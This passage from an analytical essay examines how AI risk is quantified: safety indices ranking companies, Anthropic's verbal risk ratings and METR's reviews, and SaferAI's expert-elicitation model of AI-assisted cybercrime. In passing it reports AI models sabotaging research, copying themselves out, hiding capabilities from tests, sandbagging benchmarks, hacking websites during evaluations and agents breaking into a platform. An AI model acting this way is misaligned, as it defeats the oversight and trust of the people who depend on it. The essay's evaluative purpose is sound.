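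In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, changing the scorer typically affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though they call this suggestive because they tested so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but the middle of the ranking was unstable. One model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 positions.

Averaging tests also assumes that they measure something in common. One of the two tests behind the index's weapons score is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined how 81 models did on 398 HarmBench items. A statistical model with three dimensions, for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material, predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single tendency to refuse. The Systemic Risk Index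 avoids some of this problem by using only the chemical and biological requests.

Stewart and colleagues also warn about tests that nearly every model passes. The index's weapons score includes one, HarmBench, on which five companies scored between 94 and 97. The same five scored between 25 and 77 on the other weapons test, SOSBench, so SOSBench almost entirely determines their order on the weapons score.

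Some evidence suggests that different safety tests overlap. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares AgentHarm, one of the index's cyber tests, with a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After adjusting for general knowledge, it finds a correlation of 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives less reason to rely on a combined score. It estimates, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), how reliably a combined score over four benchmarks separates models when the benchmarks or the surrounding software change. The interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which the paper considers too wide to support using such a score in deployment decisions.

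### What could falsify a grade

The grade combines a claim about tests with a claim about the world. The claim about tests is that a model gets a certain score under certain conditions. Outsiders can check this by rerunning the tests, because Emmerson and colleagues released their code, data and results. If Anthropic's models got 60 instead of 73.5 under the same conditions, the published score would be wrong. Critics can also trace the score to its parts and dispute each one, such as the weight on loss of control. This makes the score much easier to audit than the reactor study, whose calculations reviewers could barely follow. The tests will become harder to repeat as companies change or retire the tested models and the AI graders.

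The heading "systemic risk" suggests the second claim, about harm in the world. But a B+ gives no probability of an attack or expected number of victims. If someone used a B+ model to shut down a power grid, a defender of the grade could say that B+ never meant zero risk. If no F+ model contributed to a disaster in ten years, a defender could say that the risk was real and people were lucky. Even a forecaster who says 10% gets a worse Brier score when the event occurs, but nobody can compute a Brier score for a B+ because it isn't a probability.

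Someone could use the grades to make a prediction, for example that models graded D or below will give working help with cyberattacks at least twice as often, per million conversations, as models graded B or above. They could then check the prediction against company logs, but would have to account for differences in users and for safeguards outside the model.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a first step toward such rates. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, usually without intervals. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. The hate or toxicity requests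 were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. The estimated rate of unrefused requests is therefore about one in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. An auditor with access to logs could check these rates, but they would not show how many people came to harm.

Emmerson and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, writing that the dashboard does not provide a complete measure of systemic risk or certify anyone as safe. Their survey suggests that only some readers understand this. They asked a convenience sample of 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate their understanding from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score represents, but only ten did for what it does not represent. Only 12 gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the dashboard makes clear that one score cannot show an organization to be "safe".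 The survey did not test whether the participants' understanding was correct.

### Grading companies instead of models

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers the same nine companies but grades their practices. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models or protects whistleblowers. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

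| Company | Systemic Risk Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, B+ | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 2nd, B | 2nd, C |
| xAI | 3rd, C+ | 7th, F |
| Z.ai | 4th, C+ | 5th, D− |
| Google | 5th, C | 3rd, C |
| Alibaba | 6th, C | 6th, D− |
| Meta | 7th, D+ | 4th, D+ |
| DeepSeek | 8th, D | 8th, F |
| Mistral | 9th, F+ | 9th, F |

The two rankings agree at the top and bottom and differ in the middle. The differences don't mean that either ranking is wrong, because a company can have a model that refuses harmful requests and a poor safety organization. For example, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and testing xAI's models could not have revealed that. The rankings are also not fully independent, because both include HarmBench, which the AI Safety Index counts through a Stanford benchmark suite called HELM Safety.

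The AI Safety Index is harder to audit. The institute publishes its evidence, but the experts choose their own weights within each domain. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed, which would be the natural error bar. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering was one of the indicators.

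Its letter grades are as sensitive to cutoffs as EuroSafeAI's. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. If four experts graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B− instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.03, enough for a C+. xAI got an F with 0.65 because the lowest passing grade starts at 0.7.

### The case for an index

The institute says it publishes grades to put reputational pressure on companies, because competition may reward profit over safety. Axios covered the latest edition in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which led with the finding that large companies had weakened key commitments, then gave the grades. Few readers would have worked through evidence on 37 indicators to learn this. It is less clear whether the pressure works. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing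 a more detailed safety framework, but the same edition reports that four companies, including Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development.

People have long made the same argument for indices in other fields. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, accept that an index simplifies reality but value it for focusing policy debates. A journalist comparing nine companies will use some summary, and one that shows its component scores is better than favorable results that a company picked itself.

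This defense is strongest when readers can see how much the result depends on the method. The European Commission's research center, JRC (2005), recommends testing an index by varying its weights and other choices, and warns that presenting the same information differently can change the policy message. EuroSafeAI's dashboard lets any visitor do some of this testing. Mistral comes last in both the average and worst-case views, and also when all 17 test scores count equally. Z.ai leads xAI by about two points on the average and trails by less than one in the worst case, so a reader has little reason to prefer either.

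## "Very low" and "low": ratings in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophe from its own models in words, without the numerical cutoffs that letter grades in a composite index have. In August 2026 it raised one rating from "very low" to "low". It publishes long arguments for these ratings and has let METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, review several of them.

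### From "very low" to "low"

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It assessed the risk that a misaligned model, roughly one that acts against its developers' intentions, might do something on its own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It again accepted "very low but not negligible" but called several of the supporting claims weak.

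Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out on August 14, gave the new rating.

| Report | Main models | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

Model 2 is a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Because each report covers different models, a change in the rating could mean that the models had become more dangerous, that Anthropic had learned something about them, or that Anthropic had become more cautious.

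### How Anthropic splits up the harm

In the August report, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that nobody prevents. It sorts misalignment into known forms, which it has reason to think exist, and unknown forms. It then divides the severe unknown forms in two. Pervasive misalignment would appear across many kinds of input, so testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances, so testing might miss it. For each type,

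expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm not prevented.

Anthropic gives words instead of numbers for these factors.

| Type | Does it exist, and how harmful is it? | Would anyone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

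The analysis covers eight pathways to catastrophe. In some, a model sabotages safety research or quietly does it badly. In others, it plants flaws in future models, copies itself to outside computers, keeps running in secret inside Anthropic, or interferes with other AI developers or governments. Anthropic argues separately that it can stop the irreversible threats among these. To cover the rest of the risk, it also claims that the list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from misalignment someone creates on purpose is low.

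In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi went through the argument claim by claim and doubted that the list of pathways was sufficient. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then built its defenses around them, so good defenses on those eight are weak evidence about the risk from any other pathway. Kaplan and Garrick's table had a line for "other" scenarios, and Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient amounts to rating those scenarios "low".

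### Multiplying and adding words

The formula needs numbers, but thezvi found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the report. Readers can therefore follow the argument correctly and still reach very different totals. One reader might put "very unlikely" at 1% and a "somewhat likely" chance of prevention at 80%. Pervasive misalignment would then contribute 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of the harm it could do. Another reader might choose 10% and 55%, which gives 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%, more than 20 times as much. Both must also estimate the harm itself, because Anthropic gives no separate rating for how bad pervasive misalignment would be.

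Anthropic also has to combine verbal ratings when several arguments support the same claim. It gives four reasons to doubt that severe pervasive misalignment exists. According to the report's headings, experience with earlier models and tests of the current models each make it "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and a look at how the current models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from these four arguments that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

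Whether that step is sound depends on how independent the reasons are. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each "unlikely" reason alone would lower that to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" reason to 40%. The first kind of reason multiplies the odds by 1/4 and the second by 2/3. If all four reasons are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3, or a probability of 2.7%. If they all depend on the same observation, the probability stays near 20%.

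The four reasons do share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they could not plan or carry out harmful acts without leaving signs that its oversight would catch. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety arguments applies directly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if the first claim is true and one in 100 if it is false. If there is a 10% chance that it is false, the total is

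0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900, eleven times the figure for the case where the claim is true.

The evidence for the first claim is that the models do poorly on tests of hidden reasoning and of disguising their actions. As thezvi points out, a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize such a test and hide those capabilities. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

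The first claim is important because Anthropic treats the absence of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone was to notice misalignment if it existed. If an observer starts with a 10% probability of hidden misalignment and the company would notice it nine times in ten, seeing none lowers the probability to about 1%. If the company would notice it three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 7%. thezvi argues that the chance of noticing may be lower than Anthropic thinks, citing an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by incidents at OpenAI.

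Verbal ratings are also hard to add. The total includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates "low". A sum of harms cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the total is at least "low" whatever the other terms are. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for the total. It could be using "low" more loosely for the part than for the whole, but readers cannot check this.

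### One word for danger and doubt

Anthropic said it gave the higher rating mainly because of uncertainty. According to thezvi's summary, the report's claims imply that the risk from the eight pathways is "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" out of caution, "due to increased uncertainty". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

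Raising a rating because of doubt can be correct. Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, which is a mean, and wider uncertainty can raise a mean without changing the median, as with the reactor study's log-normal distributions. If the incidents widened Anthropic's 90% range from a factor of five to a factor of 30 either way but left its median estimate unchanged, the expected harm rose about fivefold.

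But in that case the arguments no longer support "very low", because the expected harm already includes the doubt. If Anthropic instead meant that the expected harm was still very low and it had added a safety margin, the published rating is not an estimate of expected harm. Both readings are reasonable, but the company's two statements are consistent only under the second.

A reader who sees "low" therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or has become less sure that they are safe. A company that has found a real danger should restrict the model or strengthen its safeguards, while one that has lost confidence in its evidence should look for better evidence first. A "very low" rating in the next report would also be ambiguous, because it could mean safer models or better tests of the same models.

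According to thezvi, "very low" would be misleading and "medium" better describes the same evidence. Nobody has defined the difference between "low" and "medium", so the disagreement may be about the risk or only about wording.

### A rating that Anthropic revised

In August, Anthropic revised one of its earlier ratings. It had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" in February 2026, and its August report changed that February rating to "low". The obvious reason is a gap in the protection provided by its blocking classifiers, which are filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this gap, which lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The August report covers the gap and the revision in the same section.

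So these ratings can be found wrong without a catastrophe, because they depend on factual claims about safeguards, such as whether a filter is running, that people with access can check. But no reader of the February report could have found this error, because the relevant records were inside the company. Anthropic also decided for itself how far the gap should move the rating. It had not said beforehand that a missing filter would turn "very low" into "low", so a critic who thinks the gap justified "medium" cannot point to a rule that says so.

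The revision also mixes up whether the earlier rating was reasonable with whether it was correct. "Very low" might have been a reasonable judgment given what the February team knew, but wrong given the actual state of the safeguards. A forecaster would want a record of both answers, because the first helps assess the team's judgment and the second its information.

### What METR could see

METR's 2026 reviews differ in how much its staff could see and what they were free to publish. In each one, METR accepted the rating but criticized the case for it.

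In May, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff about what the model could do. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

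The objection about sample size can be quantified. If a company asks 15 people whether a model could replace a researcher and all 15 say no, a Beta(1, 1) prior still leaves a 5% chance that more than 17% of all staff would say yes.

METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with "very low". It agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. A reader who trusted the rating in February would therefore have relied on inadequate evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material METR used, including five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

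The October review of the August misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

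Their reason for agreeing affects how long the rating can last. The word "low" doesn't distinguish a rating based on good safeguards, which may also hold for the next model, from one based on the models' limited ability, which no longer holds when the models improve.

In November, METR published two documents based on much wider access, including to the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's contribution.

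The public and private versions of the August report differed on this point. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

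If the estimate is 1.97, with a 90% range of 20% either way, a log-normal distribution puts the chance that the true speedup is above two at about 45%. In general, a point estimate just under a threshold leaves a nearly even chance that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the chance in this case, but not to the near-zero level implied by "not yet" in the public sentence.

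### Who controls the redactions

The second November document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with an unusual notice about redactions. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because a second reader of the same evidence might well have reached a different conclusion.

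Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

Reviewers with more access may be less free to publish. The October reviewers saw one document and published everything they wrote, although the company could have stopped them. The November team saw far more but could publish much less of it. Outsiders can audit the October review more easily, but the November conclusions probably rest on better evidence.

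Anthropic's reasons for withholding material have been fairly constant. In its 2025 pilot report, it redacted text that would help people misuse its models, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. The February 2026 Opus 4.6 report gives the same two reasons. In November, the company told METR it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers.

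The last reason is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If a report warns that AI progress is dangerously fast, a detailed account of how one company sped it up could make the problem worse. People or AI systems could also use descriptions of gaps in monitoring to avoid detection. Even thezvi, who wants companies to disclose more, declined to publicly explain one worry about engineered misalignment. Commercial secrecy is harder for a reader to accept, because the company that benefits from it also decides what counts as a sufficient public benefit.

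### The case for public evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An undefined rating of "low" is a good example. Cotra argues that outside investigators should instead produce evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible so that readers can form their own views.

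Cotra expects this to help companies learn from each other's methods, since they rarely share details with competitors in private. It would also bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do. Finally, it would let people judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or just friendly to the company, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

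The last point applies to METR itself. Its November reviewers may well have been right, but the public has to take their word on the redacted evidence, just as it had to take Anthropic's in August. An independent second opinion is still worth having, especially since METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's reasoning. But readers now have to trust both organizations' judgment, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

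Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible because staff time is limited and companies need to protect their secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Even if Anthropic published all its records, two readers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call the risk "low".

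### Words tied to numbers

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have dealt with that problem by giving each likelihood term a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses one set of ranges. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for American intelligence analysts, uses another.

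| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% to 100% | 80% to 95% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% | 55% to 80% |
| About even | 33% to 66% | 45% to 55% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% | 20% to 45% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Lowest term | 0% to 1% | 1% to 5% |

Intelligence analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". Anthropic's "very unlikely" could mean up to 20% on the analysts' scale but up to 10% on the climate scientists'. Stating which scale applies is more important than which one is chosen.

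Both systems also keep doubt about the evidence separate from the probability. IPCC authors can add a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The American directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. Under either system, Anthropic could have kept its likelihood term in August and lowered its stated confidence, to show readers that its best guess had stayed the same but its doubt about the evidence had grown.

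Readers may not use a word's definition even when they are given it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the IPCC authors meant. The answers often differed from the official ranges, even when people had the table of definitions. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), a study in 24 countries, found that people tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. Their answers were closer to the official meaning when the sentence gave the numbers next to the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

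If the same tendency holds for AI, many readers would think "very unlikely" means a larger risk than its authors intended. A table of definitions at the back of a 186-page report would do little to correct this, so the numbers would need to be in the same sentence as the rating.

AI companies could not use either scale unchanged for catastrophic risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction, the skeptics' 0.12% and a risk of one in a million would all get the IPCC's lowest term, and the American scale stops at 1%. The companies would need a scale with several bands below 1%, perhaps one for each factor of ten. The scale would also need to state an outcome and a period, since a "low" risk per year is very different from a "low" risk per century.

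A fair objection to such a scale is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so the bands would make guesses look more precise than they are. A company that can't choose one band can name the lowest and highest it considers plausible, following the Lewis group's answer for the control rods. Anthropic already uses "low" in a formula that multiplies probabilities, so it is already guessing at a probability, and leaving the word's range undefined hides how uncertain that guess is.

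Some of the smaller claims would even become testable. Anthropic considers it likely that someone would prevent the harm from known misalignment, in part because its monitoring would catch repeated attempts. Suppose it defined "likely" as at least 66% and had a separate team plant 20 realistic attempts for the monitors to find. Catching only eight would be strong evidence against the claim, because a system that catches 66% of attempts would catch eight or fewer less than 2% of the time.

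## A model of AI-assisted cybercrime that keeps its distributions

Anthropic multiplies factors that it describes only in words. In December 2025, SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, published a model of cybercrime that also multiplies factors but gives each one a range of numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from an amateur altering a company's invoices to a leading state stealing weapons designs. For each, it estimates the yearly damage in dollars at three levels of AI: no AI help, the best AI of autumn 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can solve practically every task in two hacking benchmarks.

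### Four factors

The expected yearly damage from one kind of attack is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Modest changes in each factor compound. In this invented example, no factor more than doubles, but the damage rises 7.5 times.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times | 20% |
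| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 2 times | 34% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 times | 34% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times | 11% |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $75 million | 7.5 times | |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the total increase is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. Murray and colleagues divided up their results this way and found that no factor consistently had the largest share across the nine scenarios. Attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of them.

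The team split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is itself a product of the steps' chances. In one scenario, attackers use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized businesses. For three of the steps, the best guesses of the chance of success without AI are 60%, 50% and 70%, which multiply to 21%.

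### What the experts answered

Nobody has measured how much an AI model with a given benchmark score helps a ransomware gang, so the team used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. The team followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons, then discuss the answers as a group and answer again alone. The organizers combine the second answers without requiring the experts to agree.

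In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) list the four parts of each question. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states a confidence from 50% to 100% that the range contains the true value. Choosing the range before the confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

For the questions about AI, experts estimated how often a gang would succeed at a given step if it had full access to a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. The ransomware scenario had ten factors, each with five tasks of rising difficulty, so every expert faced 50 such questions per round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those nine may differ from the other 34, for example if people who already worried about AI were more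 willing to give up the time.

The ranges represent uncertainty about an average, such as the success rate over many attempts. They exclude variation from one attack to the next, so the uncertainty in the results is epistemic, not aleatoric.

### From four answers to a distribution

For probabilities, the team fits a Beta distribution to the answers. For one step in the ransomware scenario, gaining administrator rights, the best guess for the probability of success without AI was 70%, with a 90% range from 25% to 90%. Beta(3, 2) fits this closely, with a peak at 67% and the same 90% range. Its mean is lower, at 60%, because the range extends further below the best guess than above it.

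Numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars have no natural upper limit. For these the team uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at the best guess m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 25 attempts a year, and the expert is 80% confident that the true figure is between 11 and 58. These limits can't be a and b, because the expert leaves a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside them. A computer therefore searches for values of a and b that put about 10% of the probability below 11 and 10% above 58, and finds roughly 0 and 100. The mean is then (0 + 4 × 25 + 100)/6, or about 33, which is a third higher than the best guess.

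Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore give the wrong expected damage. The team still asks for best guesses because experts find the most likely value easier to state than a mean. It then takes the means from the fitted distributions.

### How the network links the steps

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps and the other factors, and from those to the total damage. When a user enters a new benchmark score, every estimate that depends on it changes.

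The chance that an attack succeeds is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …,

where s₁ means that the first step succeeds, and each term also depends on the AI's benchmark score. Each term needs to mention only the step before, because an attacker who has completed that step must have completed all the earlier ones too. Like Carlsmith's six probabilities, these are conditional, so multiplying them is valid.

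At some steps, attackers have a choice of methods. If they can try two independent methods that each work 40% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%. If trying one method rules out the other, perhaps because the first attempt would expose the attacker, the chance stays at 40%.

The network leaves out other links. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. In the example above, if the doubled success rate had attracted twice as many attackers instead of 1.5 times as many, the damage would have risen tenfold.

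### Why each run uses a single expert

A Monte Carlo simulation, such as Bates's, draws many random values for each uncertain input to find the distribution of the result. Bates mixed different people's answers within a run, which lowered the mean. Each run of SaferAI's simulation instead picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions.

Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. If each run uses one expert for all four factors, the damage is either multiplied by 16 or unchanged, and the mean multiplier is 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give a mean multiplier of only 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

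Using one expert per run keeps that expert's opinions together, but the model still draws the four factors independently within each run, so it doesn't allow for errors shared across the expert's estimates. Suppose the expert's 90% range for each factor extends a factor of two either way, with log-normal distributions. If the errors are independent, the range for the total extends a factor of four either way. But if the expert has misjudged how useful AI is to criminals in general, all four estimates may be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range extends a factor of 16 either way, and the mean is nearly three times as high as with independent errors.

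### How well the experts judged their own doubt

Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean the expert always did so. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so for some experts the width of the range had little to do with their distance from the group's average. The simulation gives all nine experts equal weight. The correlation check does not measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong and a lone dissenter with a narrow range could be right.

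The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 1. Two sets of answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure only a third as large as the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor.

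In a group of nine experts, one estimate can move the mean a long way. If eight experts think AI doubles the damage and the ninth expects a thirtyfold increase, the mean is about a fivefold increase. SaferAI's results from human experts are skewed in a similar way, with a mean above the middle half of the distribution.

### AI-simulated experts

Estimating one scenario takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate AI's effects by answering as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

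Both humans and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 11. In the actual results, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

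The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty. The humans' distributions had longer tails at higher levels of AI capability, as one would expect for systems that nobody has seen, while the simulated experts' distributions were about equally wide at all three levels. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from a more capable AI, even though they were told it could do everything the weaker one could.

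In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage was lower with the AI of autumn 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts reasoned that existing tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think the shape of the ranges also contributed. The expert in the earlier example had a best guess of 25 attempts, a lopsided range and a mean of 33. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 28 but gives a symmetrical range from 20 to 36, the mean falls by 16%, to 28.

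SaferAI also checked the simulated experts for consistency. When it gave them scores on two benchmarks of similar skills, their estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the method is stable, but its estimates could still be wrong.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, raises a further concern about circularity. The system that estimates the danger is built on the same technology as the systems it assesses, and a more capable estimator might recognize the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Several SaferAI researchers, including Malcolm Murray, co-wrote the report.

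### Which inputs cause the uncertainty

In nearly all of the nine scenarios, the distribution of total damage widens as AI becomes more capable. To find the source of this spread, Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution would change if they knew one factor exactly. They found that all four factors contribute similarly. In the example where each is uncertain by a factor of two, knowing one exactly would narrow the range for the total only from a factor of 4 to 3.3.

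Studying any single factor would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. But for eight of the nine scenarios, only simulated experts estimated AI's effects, and their narrow ranges for quantities may hide differences in how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. The human experts' disagreements suggest that better evidence on the number of attacks and the damage would reduce the uncertainty more than better evidence on the attack steps.

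This analysis can rank only the uncertainties included in the model. The methodology paper identifies a large one that the model omits. Benchmark scores may understate an AI system's ability, either because testers fail to bring it out or because the system deliberately underperforms. The estimates of AI's effects all depend on these scores, so such an error would make all nine results too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that it would outweigh every other input. The model also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI and that defenders never improve, and its distributions omit the structural uncertainty about both assumptions.

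### What "current" means

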